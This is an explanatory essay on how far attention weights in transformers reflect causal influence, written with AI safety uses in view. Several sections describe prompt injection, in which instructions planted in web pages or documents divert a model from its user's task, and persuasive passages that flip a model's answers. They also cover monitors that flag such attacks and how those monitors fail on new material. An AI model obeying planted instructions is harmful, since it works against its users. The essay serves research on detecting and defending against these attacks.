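# How faithfully attention measurements track causal influence, and what they can justify in AI safety

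## What attention weights are and what makes a measurement of them faithful

Attention is the operation that moves information between words in a transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's large language models. A transformer processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it gives that token and every earlier one a share between 0 and 1, called an attention weight. Anyone who runs a model on their own hardware can record these weights during an ordinary run with little extra computation. People also find them easy to interpret as a map of which words the model drew on. Safety researchers use them to flag attacks, to find the parts of a model that produce refusals, and to steer models back towards their instructions. These uses depend on how well the weights, and the experiments built around them, track what causes a model's behaviour.

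In a prompt injection attack, an attacker plants an instruction in material a model reads, such as a web page or an email, to divert the model from its user's task. *Attention Tracker* (Hung, Ko and colleagues, 2024) reported that during these attacks attention shifts from the user's instruction to the planted one, and gave this shift as the reason models obey the attacker. That explanation may well be right, but the evidence was that attention to the user's instruction falls further under the kinds of attack that succeed more often, which doesn't show that the fall causes the success. Knowing what evidence would settle the question requires some understanding of what an attention weight does inside the model.

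### Inside an attention head

A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds its output to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel, because every layer reads from it and writes to it but it does no processing itself.

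Each layer contains attention heads, which work in parallel and move information from one token position to another, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. So if a planted instruction affects a word that the model writes later, the effect must have travelled through attention heads. Because this is true of any hijack, the interesting claim is the narrower one that a change in the attention weights was responsible.

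For the token at position *i*, with residual-stream vector $x_i$, a head does the following:

1. It multiplies $x_i$ by a matrix $W_Q$ to get a query, $q_i$. It multiplies the vector of each token *j*, up to and including *i*, by a matrix $W_K$ to get a key, $k_j$. Training sets these matrices, and they stay the same for every input.
2. It scores each token by taking the dot product of the query and that token's key and dividing by $\sqrt{d}$, where *d* is the length of the key vector.
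3. It applies the softmax function, which raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total. The results are the attention weights. They are all positive and sum to 1.
4. It multiplies each token's vector by a matrix $W_V$ to get a value vector, $v_j$, and adds up the value vectors, each multiplied by its token's attention weight.
5. It multiplies that sum by a last matrix, the output projection $W_O$, and adds the result to the residual stream at position *i*.

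In symbols, the weights and the head's output are

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}, \qquad h_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j$$

A head's output is a weighted average of value vectors, passed through the output projection. The weights depend on how well each key matches the current query. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) gives the update for a whole layer in the same simplified form, which leaves out normalization and positional encoding. The new residual stream is the old one plus the MLP's output and the outputs of all the heads. Because the heads' outputs are added together, a researcher can remove or replace one and let the rest of the model continue running.

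Elhage and colleagues stress that where an attention head takes information from is completely separable from what information it takes. Queries and keys determine the attention weights, while $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what the head copies. An attention weight therefore shows where a head takes information from but not what it copies.

The softmax matters to the hijacking story because any added text that scores well pulls weight away from the instruction, whether or not the text is malicious. If a head gives three tokens scores of 2, 1 and 0, their weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding a fourth token with a score of 2 lowers the first token's weight to 0.40, although its own score hasn't changed. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) gives a general version: if a head spreads its attention evenly, a prompt's share shrinks as 1/*t* when the text grows to *t* tokens.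 This dilution can matter, since raising the prompt's scores removed or reversed the model's forgetting of it. Even so, the paper calls attention weights alone a misleading proxy.

### What would make the hijacking claim true

If the shift in attention causes the hijack, then restoring the attention weights to what they would have been without the attack, while changing nothing else, should return the model to its task. Imposing the same shift on a harmless prompt should make the model stop doing its task.

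*How LLMs Are Persuaded* (Sun, Kong and colleagues, 2026) applies the restoring test to a related failure, in which a model answers a multiple-choice question correctly but switches to a wrong option when the prompt includes a persuasive passage. The researchers took one head in Llama-3, an open-weight model from Meta, and copied its attention weights from the run without the passage into the run with it, leaving the value vectors unchanged. The probability of the correct option rose by 42.10% on average. Replacing the head's whole output raised it by 47.28%, so the weights accounted for most of that head's effect. The test covers only questions on which persuasion had already changed the answer, and nobody knows yet whether the same heads control free-form writing. Still, it is the right sort of evidence. The team also found similar heads in a task much closer to prompt injection, where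 an instruction appended to one of four web documents urges the model to pick that document.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) offer a rival account of prompt injection in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*. They argue that models infer who wrote a piece of text from how it sounds, whatever its label, so they give planted text the user's authority if it sounds like the user. This may be compatible with the attention account, since a mistake about authorship could itself redirect attention. The attention weights would then be a late step in the causal chain, and forcing them back to normal might stop an attack without revealing why it worked.

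### Faithful and plausible explanations

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility from faithfulness, which people often conflate. An explanation of a model's output is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects the process that produced the output. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, because it has legal consequences.

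Usefulness doesn't establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, yet the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want to keep human judgement out of tests of faithfulness.

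Attention maps easily cause this confusion. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, point out that the weights form token-to-token maps that look like human reading patterns, which led many researchers to treat them as explanations. The hijacking story is appealing for the same reason, since it resembles how people forget their instructions when they are distracted.

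Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree. An explanation is an approximation, so it loses information, and a determined critic will always find some input on which it fails. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is for a particular model, task or range of inputs, and whether that is enough for the intended use.

### A ladder of causal claims

To say what is "enough", it helps to rank the claims that someone might make. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, uses a ladder with five rungs, running from weak to strong. Applied to the hijacked model, they look like this:

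1. Correlation: attention to the instruction is lower when attacks succeed.
2. Decodability: a simple classifier can tell from the model's internal state that an attack is under way. The information is there, whether or not the model uses it.
3. Intervention effect: changing a head's weights, or removing the head, changes how often attacks succeed. The effect should be larger than for comparable heads, and it should hold on inputs that played no part in choosing the head.
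4. Specific causal contribution: the change affects hijacking much more than it affects unrelated tasks, which rules out general damage to the model.
5. Mechanistic role: there is an account of what the head computes, from which inputs, and how that leads to the hijack.

Huang removed attention heads from the small language model GPT-2 but claims only the third rung for the result, which suggests that the upper rungs are hard to reach.

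*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses a coarser ladder, from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, that runs from association through intervention to counterfactuals. Both correlation and decodability count as association. The paper's running example is refusal. If a layer's activations predict whether a model will refuse, then refusal is decodable from that layer, but the layer may not be what computes it. If changing those activations changes the refusal rate, the intervention has an effect under the tested conditions. This doesn't show that the researcher has found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will survive new jailbreaks (prompts written to get past a model's safety training). A counterfactual claim concerns a single case, such as whether a particular internal change would have made the model refuse a prompt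 it complied with.

Researchers often word their claims more strongly than their evidence supports. Joshi and colleagues judged that roughly half of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers could be read as stronger than the evidence behind them. They attributed this more to unsettled vocabulary than to unreliable findings. Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* that "Validation is not identification." An experiment can show that the output changed without showing why that change identifies one mechanism rather than another. For instance, swapping activations might activate a parallel pathway that is normally inactive. None of the ten papers they audited had a section stating the assumptions needed to identify a mechanism. They report the same result for a sample of thirty, but the coders for that sample worked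 from titles, abstracts and publication details, so it is weaker evidence than its size suggests.

### What three safety uses need

How far up the ladder the evidence has to go depends on what someone wants to do with it.

A detector needs a signal that reliably predicts attacks on new inputs, but the signal doesn't have to be a cause of the model's behavior. If attention to the instruction falls only as a side effect of hijacking, the fall is still a good sign of an attack as long as the side effect keeps occurring. *AgentWatcher* (2026), a monitor for prompt injection, uses attention weights to find text that the paper describes as causally important. The monitor could work well even if that description were wrong, provided it could use the weights to find the injected text.

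Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, show that monitoring can succeed where causal analysis fails, and can fail where causal analysis finds some evidence. They studied chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. In one experiment, a monitor correctly identified which answers had changed in response to an authority's hint, but seven analyses of the model's internals failed to isolate a compact mechanism. A rule that used only the final answer did just as well as the monitor, so the reasoning may have added nothing. In another experiment, on security flaws in code, the researchers removed an internal direction associated with spotting a vulnerability. This changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, against 5 to 11 for random directions, which is some, though not overwhelming,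 evidence of a causal role. A panel of language models that had the code, the reasoning and the reference answer graded only 42% of the analyses exactly right, less than the 53% it would have scored by always giving the most common grade.

A detector stops being useful when the correlation it relies on fails on new material. Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, found that Attention Tracker did little better than chance for most model families on tasks where a model works as an agent with tools. Causal knowledge helps here because someone who knows why a signal works has a better chance of predicting when it will stop working.

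An edit, such as removing a head or redirecting its attention, requires a component that can be changed to alter the behaviour without other damage, which means the third and fourth rungs. A good detection signal isn't necessarily a good place to edit. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, studied features (patterns in activations) in GPT-2 small that respond to particular names. When the test inputs changed, the features could still respond as before even though intervening on them had much less effect. Even on familiar inputs, the model was still right on 98% of prompts after fifteen of the features were removed at once.

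Sun and colleagues measured both the benefit and the damage of an edit. They trained a small correction to the keys of the heads behind persuasion. On factual questions, it raised accuracy under persuasion by 12.30 to 41.27 percentage points across four models, and the models still gave over 95% of the correct answers they had given to prompts without persuasion. On the web-document task, a similar correction reduced how often the models chose the promoted document by 28.75 to 47.06 points, but they kept only 68% to 82% of their original choices without an attack. The edit can have a real causal effect, but few people would deploy it if it changes up to a third of ordinary decisions.

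An explanation offered as assurance has to meet the strictest standard, because it must identify the actual cause. A developer who says that a model is safe because certain heads now attend to its instructions is also implying that no other route leads to the same failure. Successful edits don't show this because, as Joshi and colleagues point out, changing a component may be sufficient to shift a behaviour while other pathways could still produce it just as well. If the developer is wrong about the cause, a regulator or a user may rely on a protection that doesn't exist.

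The evidence for all three uses comes from five main kinds of measurement. Reading attention weights can support only the bottom two rungs. Interventions can support the third and sometimes higher rungs. Attribution scores need checking against interventions before anyone treats them as causal.

- Reading weights means recording them during a normal run. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026) labels its own attention profiles "descriptive" for this reason.
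- Changing weights means raising or lowering chosen ones and rerunning the model. In *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026), for example, adding log λ to a token's score multiplies its weight by λ before the softmax rescales the total.
- Blocking attention, or attention knockout, stops chosen tokens from drawing on chosen others.
- Removing a head, or ablation, sets its contribution to zero or to an average. The closely related method of activation patching swaps in the head's output from another input.
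- Attribution, in the sense that Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Explainability for Large Language Models*, give it, assigns each part of the input a score for its contribution to the output, often from gradients, which measure how sharply the output responds to small changes.

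## Why a large attention weight need not mean a large influence

A head multiplies its weighted sum of value vectors by the output projection $W_O$. It would get the same result by projecting each value vector before adding them up:

$$h_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\,\tilde v_j, \qquad \tilde v_j = W_O v_j$$

So each token contributes its attention weight times its projected value vector, $\tilde v_j$. A token whose vector is very short adds little to the output, however much attention it gets.

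Suppose a head processes a prompt that contains a planted instruction, and attends to three tokens:

| Token | Attention weight | Length of projected value vector | Length of contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token of the prompt | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.045 |
| Word from the user's instruction | 0.07 | 1 | 0.07 |
| Word from the planted text | 0.03 | 2 | 0.06 |

The token that receives the most attention contributes the least. The planted word receives less than half as much attention as the user's word but contributes almost as much, so an attention map would badly understate its contribution.

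Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring the length of each contribution instead of the weight alone. They tried this on BERT, an early Google language model in which tokens can attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones. Within a head, the projected vectors typically ranged from 0.78 to 1.22 times the average length. That variation would distort an attention map only mildly if it were independent of the weights, but at the separator tokens that mark the end of a passage, weight and length had a rank correlation of −0.69, so the vectors tended to be shorter where the attention was greater. Separators contribute little even though they stand out in BERT's attention maps.

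BERT also reduces the contribution of common words in this way. Rarer words tended to have longer vectors (a correlation of 0.75), but rarity had almost no relation to attention weight (0.06). Without special tokens and punctuation, the correlations were 0.69 and 0.28, so the weights carry some information about rarity, but much less than the vector lengths do.

### Attention sinks

The first token in the table is an attention sink, a token that receives much attention regardless of its meaning. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, defines sinks as tokens that attract much attention but contribute little to the task. It reports that in Llama and other widely used models, the first token often gets the most attention in 98% of heads. A common explanation is that softmax forces the weights to sum to 1, so a head must distribute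 its full attention even when no token is relevant. If nearly all of it goes to a token with a very short value vector, the head's output is close to zero.

The first token seems to attract heavy attention because it has no earlier tokens to attend to, so each head gives it back its own value vector, unmixed with any other. Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, forced the sixteenth token to attend only to itself as well. In Llama-3.2-3B, the share of heads that gave this token an average weight above 0.3 rose from 0.1% to 74%. The effect appeared in all five models they tested, though in Mistral-7B the share rose only from 4% to 15%. Changing the first token's encoded position made little difference. Heavy attention to the first token therefore seems to come largely from the architecture, and we can learn little about the text from it.

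In *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026), Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues measured value vectors in five open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families. They describe the first token's value vector as 3 to 10 times shorter than a typical one in the same head. But their median length ratios range from 0.30 to 0.05, and a ratio of 0.05 would make it 20 times shorter.

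Taking the value vector into account reduces a sink's apparent importance more in some models than in others. In *Contribution Weights*, Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026) found that the first token in Llama-3.1-8B received 0.71 of the attention on average but supplied only 0.14 of the output. In a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 0.63 and 0.24. (The paper reports identical figures for the 3-billion and 8-billion-parameter models, which may be a copying error.) A token with a short value vector can still contribute more than any other single token if it receives nearly all the attention. When Mudarisov and colleagues scaled each weight by the length of the value vector, the first token was still the most frequent top contributor in about 60% of heads in Llama-3.2-1B and 51% in Gemma-7B.

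Sinks do have some influence, though. In all five of Mudarisov and colleagues' models, the sink's value vector pointed slightly against those of other tokens, with a typical cosine of −0.1 to −0.2. (A cosine of 1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle and −1 the opposite direction.) Cunningham and Muça Cirone think this opposition is useful. A head gives many irrelevant tokens small weights, and because their value vectors partly share a direction, their contributions add up to a drift that the sink cancels. When they shrank the sink's value vector towards zero in most layers of Llama-3.1-8B, the model got steadily worse at predicting text. This shows that the vector matters, but because they shrank the whole vector, the experiment can't separate the effect of the cancelling from that of anything else the vector carries.

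A sink's weight also controls how much the other tokens contribute. If someone blocks attention to the first token in the table, softmax rescales the other two weights from 0.07 and 0.03 to 0.70 and 0.30, and their contributions grow tenfold, to 0.70 and 0.60. Removing the token that contributed least therefore changes the head's output most. For the same reason, when attention shifts from the sink to the user's instruction, the instruction contributes more, even though the sink itself contributed little.

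### Correcting for length and direction

Kobayashi and colleagues' correction treats two long vectors as two large contributions even when they point in opposite directions and cancel out. Cunningham and Muça Cirone's contribution weights take direction into account:

$$c_{ij} = \frac{\langle h_i,\ \alpha_{ij}\tilde v_j\rangle}{\lVert h_i\rVert^2} = \alpha_{ij}\cdot\frac{\lVert \tilde v_j\rVert}{\lVert h_i\rVert}\cdot\cos(h_i,\tilde v_j)$$

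A token's contribution weight is the share of the output that it supplies in the output's own direction. Contribution weights sum to 1, and a negative one means that the token's contribution points against the output. If the two words in the table point the same way and the sink points exactly the opposite way, the output has length 0.07 + 0.06 − 0.045 = 0.085, and the contribution weights are 0.82 for the user's word, 0.71 for the planted word and −0.53 for the sink. Real sinks oppose the other tokens far less directly, but the example shows how a token with 90% of the attention can have a negative contribution weight.

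For tokens after the first in Llama-3.1-8B, attention weights alone accounted for 45% of the variance in contribution. Multiplying the weights by length raised this to 58%, and multiplying them by the cosine instead raised it to 83%, so direction matters more than length for these tokens. For the first token, weights alone accounted for only 8%.

Cunningham and Muça Cirone then tested whether the corrected measure identifies the tokens that matter. They ranked tokens by each measure in four open-weight models, set the projected value vectors of the top-ranked tokens to zero in every layer, and recorded how much worse the model became at predicting text. The better the ranking, the more this should hurt prediction. Prediction worsened most when tokens were ranked by contribution weights, less with length-corrected weights, and least with raw attention weights.

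However, the main test exempted sinks from removal. Without that exemption, removing the tokens with the highest attention weights made the models collapse immediately, while removing those with the highest contribution weights caused a more gradual decline. By the test's own rule, this looks more like a success for attention weights, since the tokens they ranked highest were ones the models couldn't do without. The paper counts it as a failure on the grounds that sinks carry no meaning. Contribution weights seem to be the better guide to where a head's content comes from, but they can miss tokens that the model needs for other reasons.

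### Two tokens that carry the same information

A token that contributes a lot to a head's output may appear not to matter when a researcher removes it. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) describes a head that gives an attention weight of 0.5 to each of two tokens with the same value vector. Each token contributes half of that vector, so the output is the vector itself. If a researcher blocks attention to one token, softmax gives the other a weight of 1, and the output stays the same. The output changes only if the researcher blocks attention to both tokens.

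There is a general formula behind this. Blocking token *k* multiplies every other weight by $1/(1-\alpha_{ik})$, so the output changes by

$$h_i' - h_i = \frac{\alpha_{ik}}{1-\alpha_{ik}}\,\bigl(h_i - \tilde v_k\bigr)$$

The effect of blocking a token depends on how much its projected value vector differs from the head's original output, and is zero when the two are equal. If an attacker plants the same instruction twice and a head splits its attention equally between the copies, each copy can supply half of the output, yet blocking either one might show no effect. Setting one copy's value vector to zero would instead halve the output, because the weights would stay at 0.5 each.

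Edin and colleagues prove that gradients have the same blind spot. Let $a_j$ be token *j*'s score before the softmax, *z* the model output of interest, and $g_j$ the sensitivity of *z* to token *j*'s weight. Then

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial a_j} = \alpha_j \sum_{k \ne j} \alpha_k\,(g_j - g_k)$$

If all the tokens with sizeable weights have the same $g$, the gradient is close to zero, because raising one token's score increases its weight by exactly as much as it reduces the combined weight of the others.

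This happens often in practice. The researchers looked at the most important 1% of attention weights and counted cases where every token with a weight above 0.01 had nearly the same sensitivity. They found such cases in every input, with an average of 65 to 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset. The thresholds were somewhat arbitrary, so the exact counts don't mean much. Stronger evidence is that removing the two largest scores together in these cases consistently had more effect than the sum of their separate effects. The researchers also built a corrected gradient method that estimates the joint effect.

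In the two-token case, the attention weights are the better guide, since each token supplied half of the output. A small effect from removing one token doesn't show that its weight was misleading.

### Averages over heads and mixtures across layers

Researchers often average attention over many heads into a single map. The average counts every head equally, although heads copy different information and their output vectors differ in length. If one head gives the user's instruction a weight of 0.8 and nine others put all their weight on the sink, the average is 0.08, which hides the only head that was attending to the instruction. Rare but essential heads exist. Mudarisov and colleagues found one in the first layer of Gemma-7B whose removal did so much damage that they had to exempt it to interpret their other results on that model.

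Averaging over layers adds another problem, because what a position represents changes from layer to layer. The vector at a word's position starts out representing that word, and each layer adds information from other positions. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, used gradients to estimate how much of the vector at each position in BERT still came from the word there. The median was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the twelfth and last. In the last two layers, another word was the largest contributor at 30% of positions.

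A simple linear map could still recover 93% of the original words from the last layer, so there is some basis for labelling a deep position with its word. But a head that attends to that position may be using other information stored there. In models like Llama, tokens attend only to themselves and earlier tokens. If planted text comes after the user's instruction, its positions may therefore hold information about the instruction by the middle layers. A head in a late layer that attends to the planted text could then be retrieving the user's instruction.

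Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, offered two ways to trace deep attention back to the input words. Attention rollout starts by averaging the heads in each layer and mixing the result with the residual stream in equal parts:

$$A_l = 0.5\,W_l + 0.5\,I$$

Here $W_l$ is the averaged attention matrix of layer *l*, and the identity matrix *I* represents what each position keeps of itself. Multiplying the combined matrices from the first layer upwards gives each input word's share at each position. Attention flow treats the same weights as pipe capacities and computes the maximum flow from an input word to a position in a deeper layer. A path's strength is the product of its weights in rollout, but is limited by its smallest weight in flow.

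Both methods assume that attention weights show what proportion of the information moves, which the table at the start of this section contradicts. They leave out the value vectors and the effects of the MLPs. They also assume that the residual stream and the attention output contribute equally, regardless of their actual sizes.

Even so, attention rollout and attention flow can improve on raw weights. Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether a verb should be singular or plural, and measured each word's importance by blanking it out. Raw attention had a correlation of 0.69 with importance in the first layer, but only −0.11 to 0.29 in the other five. In the last layer, rollout reached 0.71 and flow 0.70. The improvement didn't carry over to a model that classifies the sentiment of reviews, where all three methods' correlations with gradients stayed below 0.15.

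Those models let tokens attend in both directions. Abnar and Zuidema warned that both methods would favour the earliest tokens in models that only look backwards, and attention sinks make this bias severe. Suppose every later token gives the first token 0.7 of its attention in each layer, about the average in Llama-3.1-8B. Rollout halves this to 0.35, and whatever reaches the first token stays there. After ten layers, rollout attributes $1 - 0.65^{10}$, or 99%, of every later position to the first token.

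*AtMan* (2023) tested rollout on generative models. On a question-answering dataset, rollout had an average precision of 23.1, against 73.7 for the paper's own method, which changes the attention given to each token and records the effect on the output. The comparison is a little unfair, because rollout wasn't designed for such models and the researchers had to adapt it. Flow was too slow for them to run. People still use rollout, sometimes with suitable care. For example, *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) specifies that "influence" in its results means influence within rollout's approximation, not in the model's actual hidden states.

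### Different weights, same output

Brunner and colleagues also proved that a head's output usually doesn't determine its attention weights. For example, if a head's value vectors are single numbers and three tokens have the values 0, 1 and 2, then weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 give an output of 1, and so do weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. The middle token has the largest weight in the first case and the smallest in the second, but the head passes the same number to the rest of the model.

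The general result follows from counting unknowns and equations. Each token's weight is an unknown. To produce a given output, the weights must satisfy one equation for each entry of the value vector, plus one requiring them to sum to 1. BERT's value vectors have 64 entries, so beyond 65 tokens there are more unknowns than equations, and infinitely many sets of weights produce the same output, except in extreme cases such as a head that puts all its attention on one token. Prompts today often have thousands of tokens, so this condition is easy to meet.

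Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, pointed out a gap in this argument. A head computes its weights from queries and keys, whose limited length restricts the possible patterns, so it may be unable to produce some of the alternative weights. The weights are more tightly determined than Brunner and colleagues thought, though still not always unique.

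The proof shows that part of the pattern on an attention map can make no difference to the output. The existence of other sets of weights doesn't show that the set the model used had no effect. Brunner and colleagues suggested subtracting the part that makes no difference and calling the rest effective attention. In BERT's middle layers, this removes the peak at the separator tokens, which agrees with what Kobayashi and colleagues found by measuring lengths.

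Effective attention can include negative weights, which are hard to interpret as shares. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (Naim and Asher, 2024) proposed a version whose weights sum to 1. These weights can still be negative, although the paper argues that they never are. In the three-token head above, its projection turns weights of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 into roughly 0.76, 0.33 and −0.09. The paper also showed that swapping one set of these corrected weights for another shifts a model's predictions. This supports a causal role for the part that remains, but it is also to be expected, because the correction keeps only differences that change the head's output.

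### When weight and influence agree

Cunningham and Muça Cirone note that treating attention weights as contributions assumes that the projected value vectors have about the same length and all point in roughly the same direction as the output. The assumption about length may be a reasonable approximation if the sink is excluded, since Mudarisov and colleagues found that other tokens' value vectors have nearly constant lengths within a head, though they measured them before the output projection. The assumption about direction fails badly in Llama-3.1-8B, where the average cosine between a projected value vector and the output was about 0.01, with a wide spread.

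Comparing the same token's attention weight in the same head across two prompts is safer than comparing the weights of different tokens within one prompt. In the first layer, a token's value vector doesn't depend on the surrounding text, so its contribution to the head's output is exactly proportional to its weight. In deeper layers, this holds only to the extent that the value vector stays the same between prompts. The persuasion experiment by Sun and colleagues met this condition by holding the head's value vectors fixed.

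Attention weights are also more reliable for a single head than for an average across heads, and more reliable in early layers, where positions still mostly represent their own words. They better predict the effect of blocking a token when no other token carries the same information. These conditions concern only what reaches the head's output. A head can copy the user's instruction in full without changing the answer if later layers don't use what it wrote.

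## Experiments that change attention weights and observe the output

Whether later layers use what a head copies depends on the whole model, so it can't be calculated from a single head. The direct test is to change the attention weights, run the rest of the model, and observe the output. In 2019, researchers did this to find out whether attention maps explain predictions, and the predictions often changed much less than expected from the maps. More recently, researchers have often succeeded in making language models follow instructions by changing attention weights. These results are compatible because changing attention may change a model's behaviour even if attention wasn't the reason for the original behaviour.

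### The dispute of 2019 and 2020

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied small classifiers that worked quite differently from today's language models. Each classifier used a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads the words of a text once forwards and once backwards and produces a vector, the hidden state, for each word. A single attention layer gave each hidden state a weight, and the classifier made its prediction from the weighted sum. The tasks included judging the sentiment of film reviews, sorting news articles, detecting diabetes from hospital discharge notes and answering questions about a passage. At the time, many researchers presented the weights as showing which words were responsible for the prediction.

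If attention weights show which words matter to the output, they should agree with other measures of importance. Jain and Wallace compared them with gradients, and with the change in output when they deleted each word in turn. They used Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that two measures rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Unrelated rankings would give 0. On film reviews, the average τ between attention and gradients was 0.37, which means the two agreed on which word mattered more in a little over two-thirds of pairs. Averages on the other datasets ran from 0.08 to 0.47. Comparing attention with word deletion gave similar figures, from 0.05 to 0.44.

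Agreement was much better, at 0.48 to 0.84, in a simpler model that encoded each word separately. Some of that agreement is built in. Jain and Wallace held the attention weights fixed when they computed gradients, so the gradient for word *t* is proportional to

$$\sum_s \alpha_s\,\theta\cdot\frac{\partial h_s}{\partial x_t}$$

where $h_s$ is the hidden state at position *s*, $\alpha_s$ is its attention weight and $\theta$ holds the classifier's own weights. In the simpler model, word *t* affects only its own hidden state, so the sum has one term and the word's attention weight is a factor in it. In a BiLSTM every hidden state can depend on every word. A word with a tiny weight can therefore influence the output through its neighbours, and Jain and Wallace suspected that this was the main problem. The deletion test has no such built-in agreement, and there too the simpler model's weights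 did better, by about 0.375 on average.

Next, they changed the weights and kept the rest of the trained model fixed. In one experiment, they shuffled each text's weights among its words 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. For many texts the change was small, even when one word had originally received most of the attention. In another, they searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). The search often came close to the maximum possible difference, which occurs only when no word receives weight in both sets. For one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative weights highlighted "was", but the model gave the review a score of 0.01 both times.

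When the model is confident, the alternative weights found by this search could have changed the raw score a lot while keeping the probability within the permitted 0.01 of the original. For example, a probability of 0.01 corresponds to a raw score of about −4.6, but any raw score below −3.9 would stay within that limit. Jain and Wallace acknowledged that gradients aren't a ground truth, that unimportant words may add noise to τ, and that the model's own attention layer might never produce the alternative weights.

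In one exception, moving the attention changed a model's prediction that a patient had diabetes. Jain and Wallace thought this was because a few words in the patient's notes were near-certain signs of the disease. A long film review, by contrast, may repeat its verdict many times. An instruction in a prompt could be closer to the diabetes case, since often only one sentence states it.

*Staying True to Your Word* (Tutek and Šnajder, 2020) summarises three other papers that shaped the dispute. In one of them, Serrano and Smith (2019) removed highly weighted items and looked at how the decision changed. They concluded that attention isn't a fail-safe indicator of importance.

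In reply to Jain and Wallace, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) argued that a prediction can have several valid explanations, so finding a second set of weights doesn't discredit the first. They also argued that alternative weights should come from a trained model, whereas Jain and Wallace had imposed theirs on a model that was already trained. When they trained new models to match the original's predictions with very different attention, training rarely produced alternatives as extreme as Jain and Wallace's.

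The demand for a trained model seems less relevant to causation. To learn whether attention to "waste" produced a prediction, we need to know what the original model would have done with different weights. A newly trained model has different hidden states too, so its behaviour is weak evidence about the original. Tutek and Šnajder repeated the training experiment and found the results hard to interpret. A model trained to copy another's predictions also copies its mistakes, which pushes it towards the same patterns in the data. If its attention still ends up very different, nobody can tell whether that attention is a misleading explanation or another good one.

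The point that a prediction can have several valid explanations is stronger. Naim and Asher give the example of a film review with several favourable passages, any one of which would be enough for a favourable verdict. The weights could accurately record which passage the model used, even though it would have reached the same verdict from another. Jain and Wallace showed that particular weights often weren't necessary for a prediction. This limits what we can learn from an attention map, but it doesn't show that the model ignored the words it attended to.

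Pruthi and colleagues (2019) added a penalty during training that kept attention away from chosen words, and the models stayed accurate. In a recurrent network, information about those words can still reach the classifier through the hidden states of other words. A model that exploits a bias in its data could therefore learn to hide this from anyone who inspects its attention.

### What carries over to language models

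Naim and Asher note that the early experiments by Jain and Wallace and by Wiegreffe and Pinter didn't use full transformers. Some of the lessons still apply to transformers.

The mixing of words does carry over to transformers. Tutek and Šnajder blamed the mixing on training, which gives a classifier no incentive to preserve a word's identity at that word's position. They tried adding the word's original vector back into the hidden state, penalising the distance between the two, and training the model to guess masked words as well as classify. They concluded that such remedies can make attention a credible explanation, but they judged credibility by whether attention falls on words a human reader would call relevant, which Jacovi and Goldberg would call plausibility. Transformers already have similar features, because the residual stream carries each word's vector forward and language models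 are trained to predict words. But BERT had both features, and Brunner and colleagues still traced only about a tenth of a typical final-layer vector to the word at its own position.

Today's models may be more sensitive to altered attention weights. The early classifiers mostly chose between two or three labels, so many internal changes could leave the answer the same. A language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and small changes can change the rest of a long response. But safety researchers often reduce the response to a single label, such as whether the model refused, and many of those changes may not affect the label.

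The results are also harder to interpret when a model has many heads. In a BiLSTM classifier, everything passes through one attention layer just before the output. Llama-3.3-70B has 5,120 heads, 64 in each of its 80 layers. If changing one head's weights doesn't affect the output, other heads may have supplied the same information. Changing the weights in every head also alters the vectors from which later layers compute their queries, keys and values, so the result may show that attention matters without showing which weights were responsible.

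Naim and Asher argue that attention must have a causal role, because a transformer without it would be no better than its MLPs. Their argument holds for attention layers as a whole, but it doesn't show that the large weights on a particular attention map explain a particular response.

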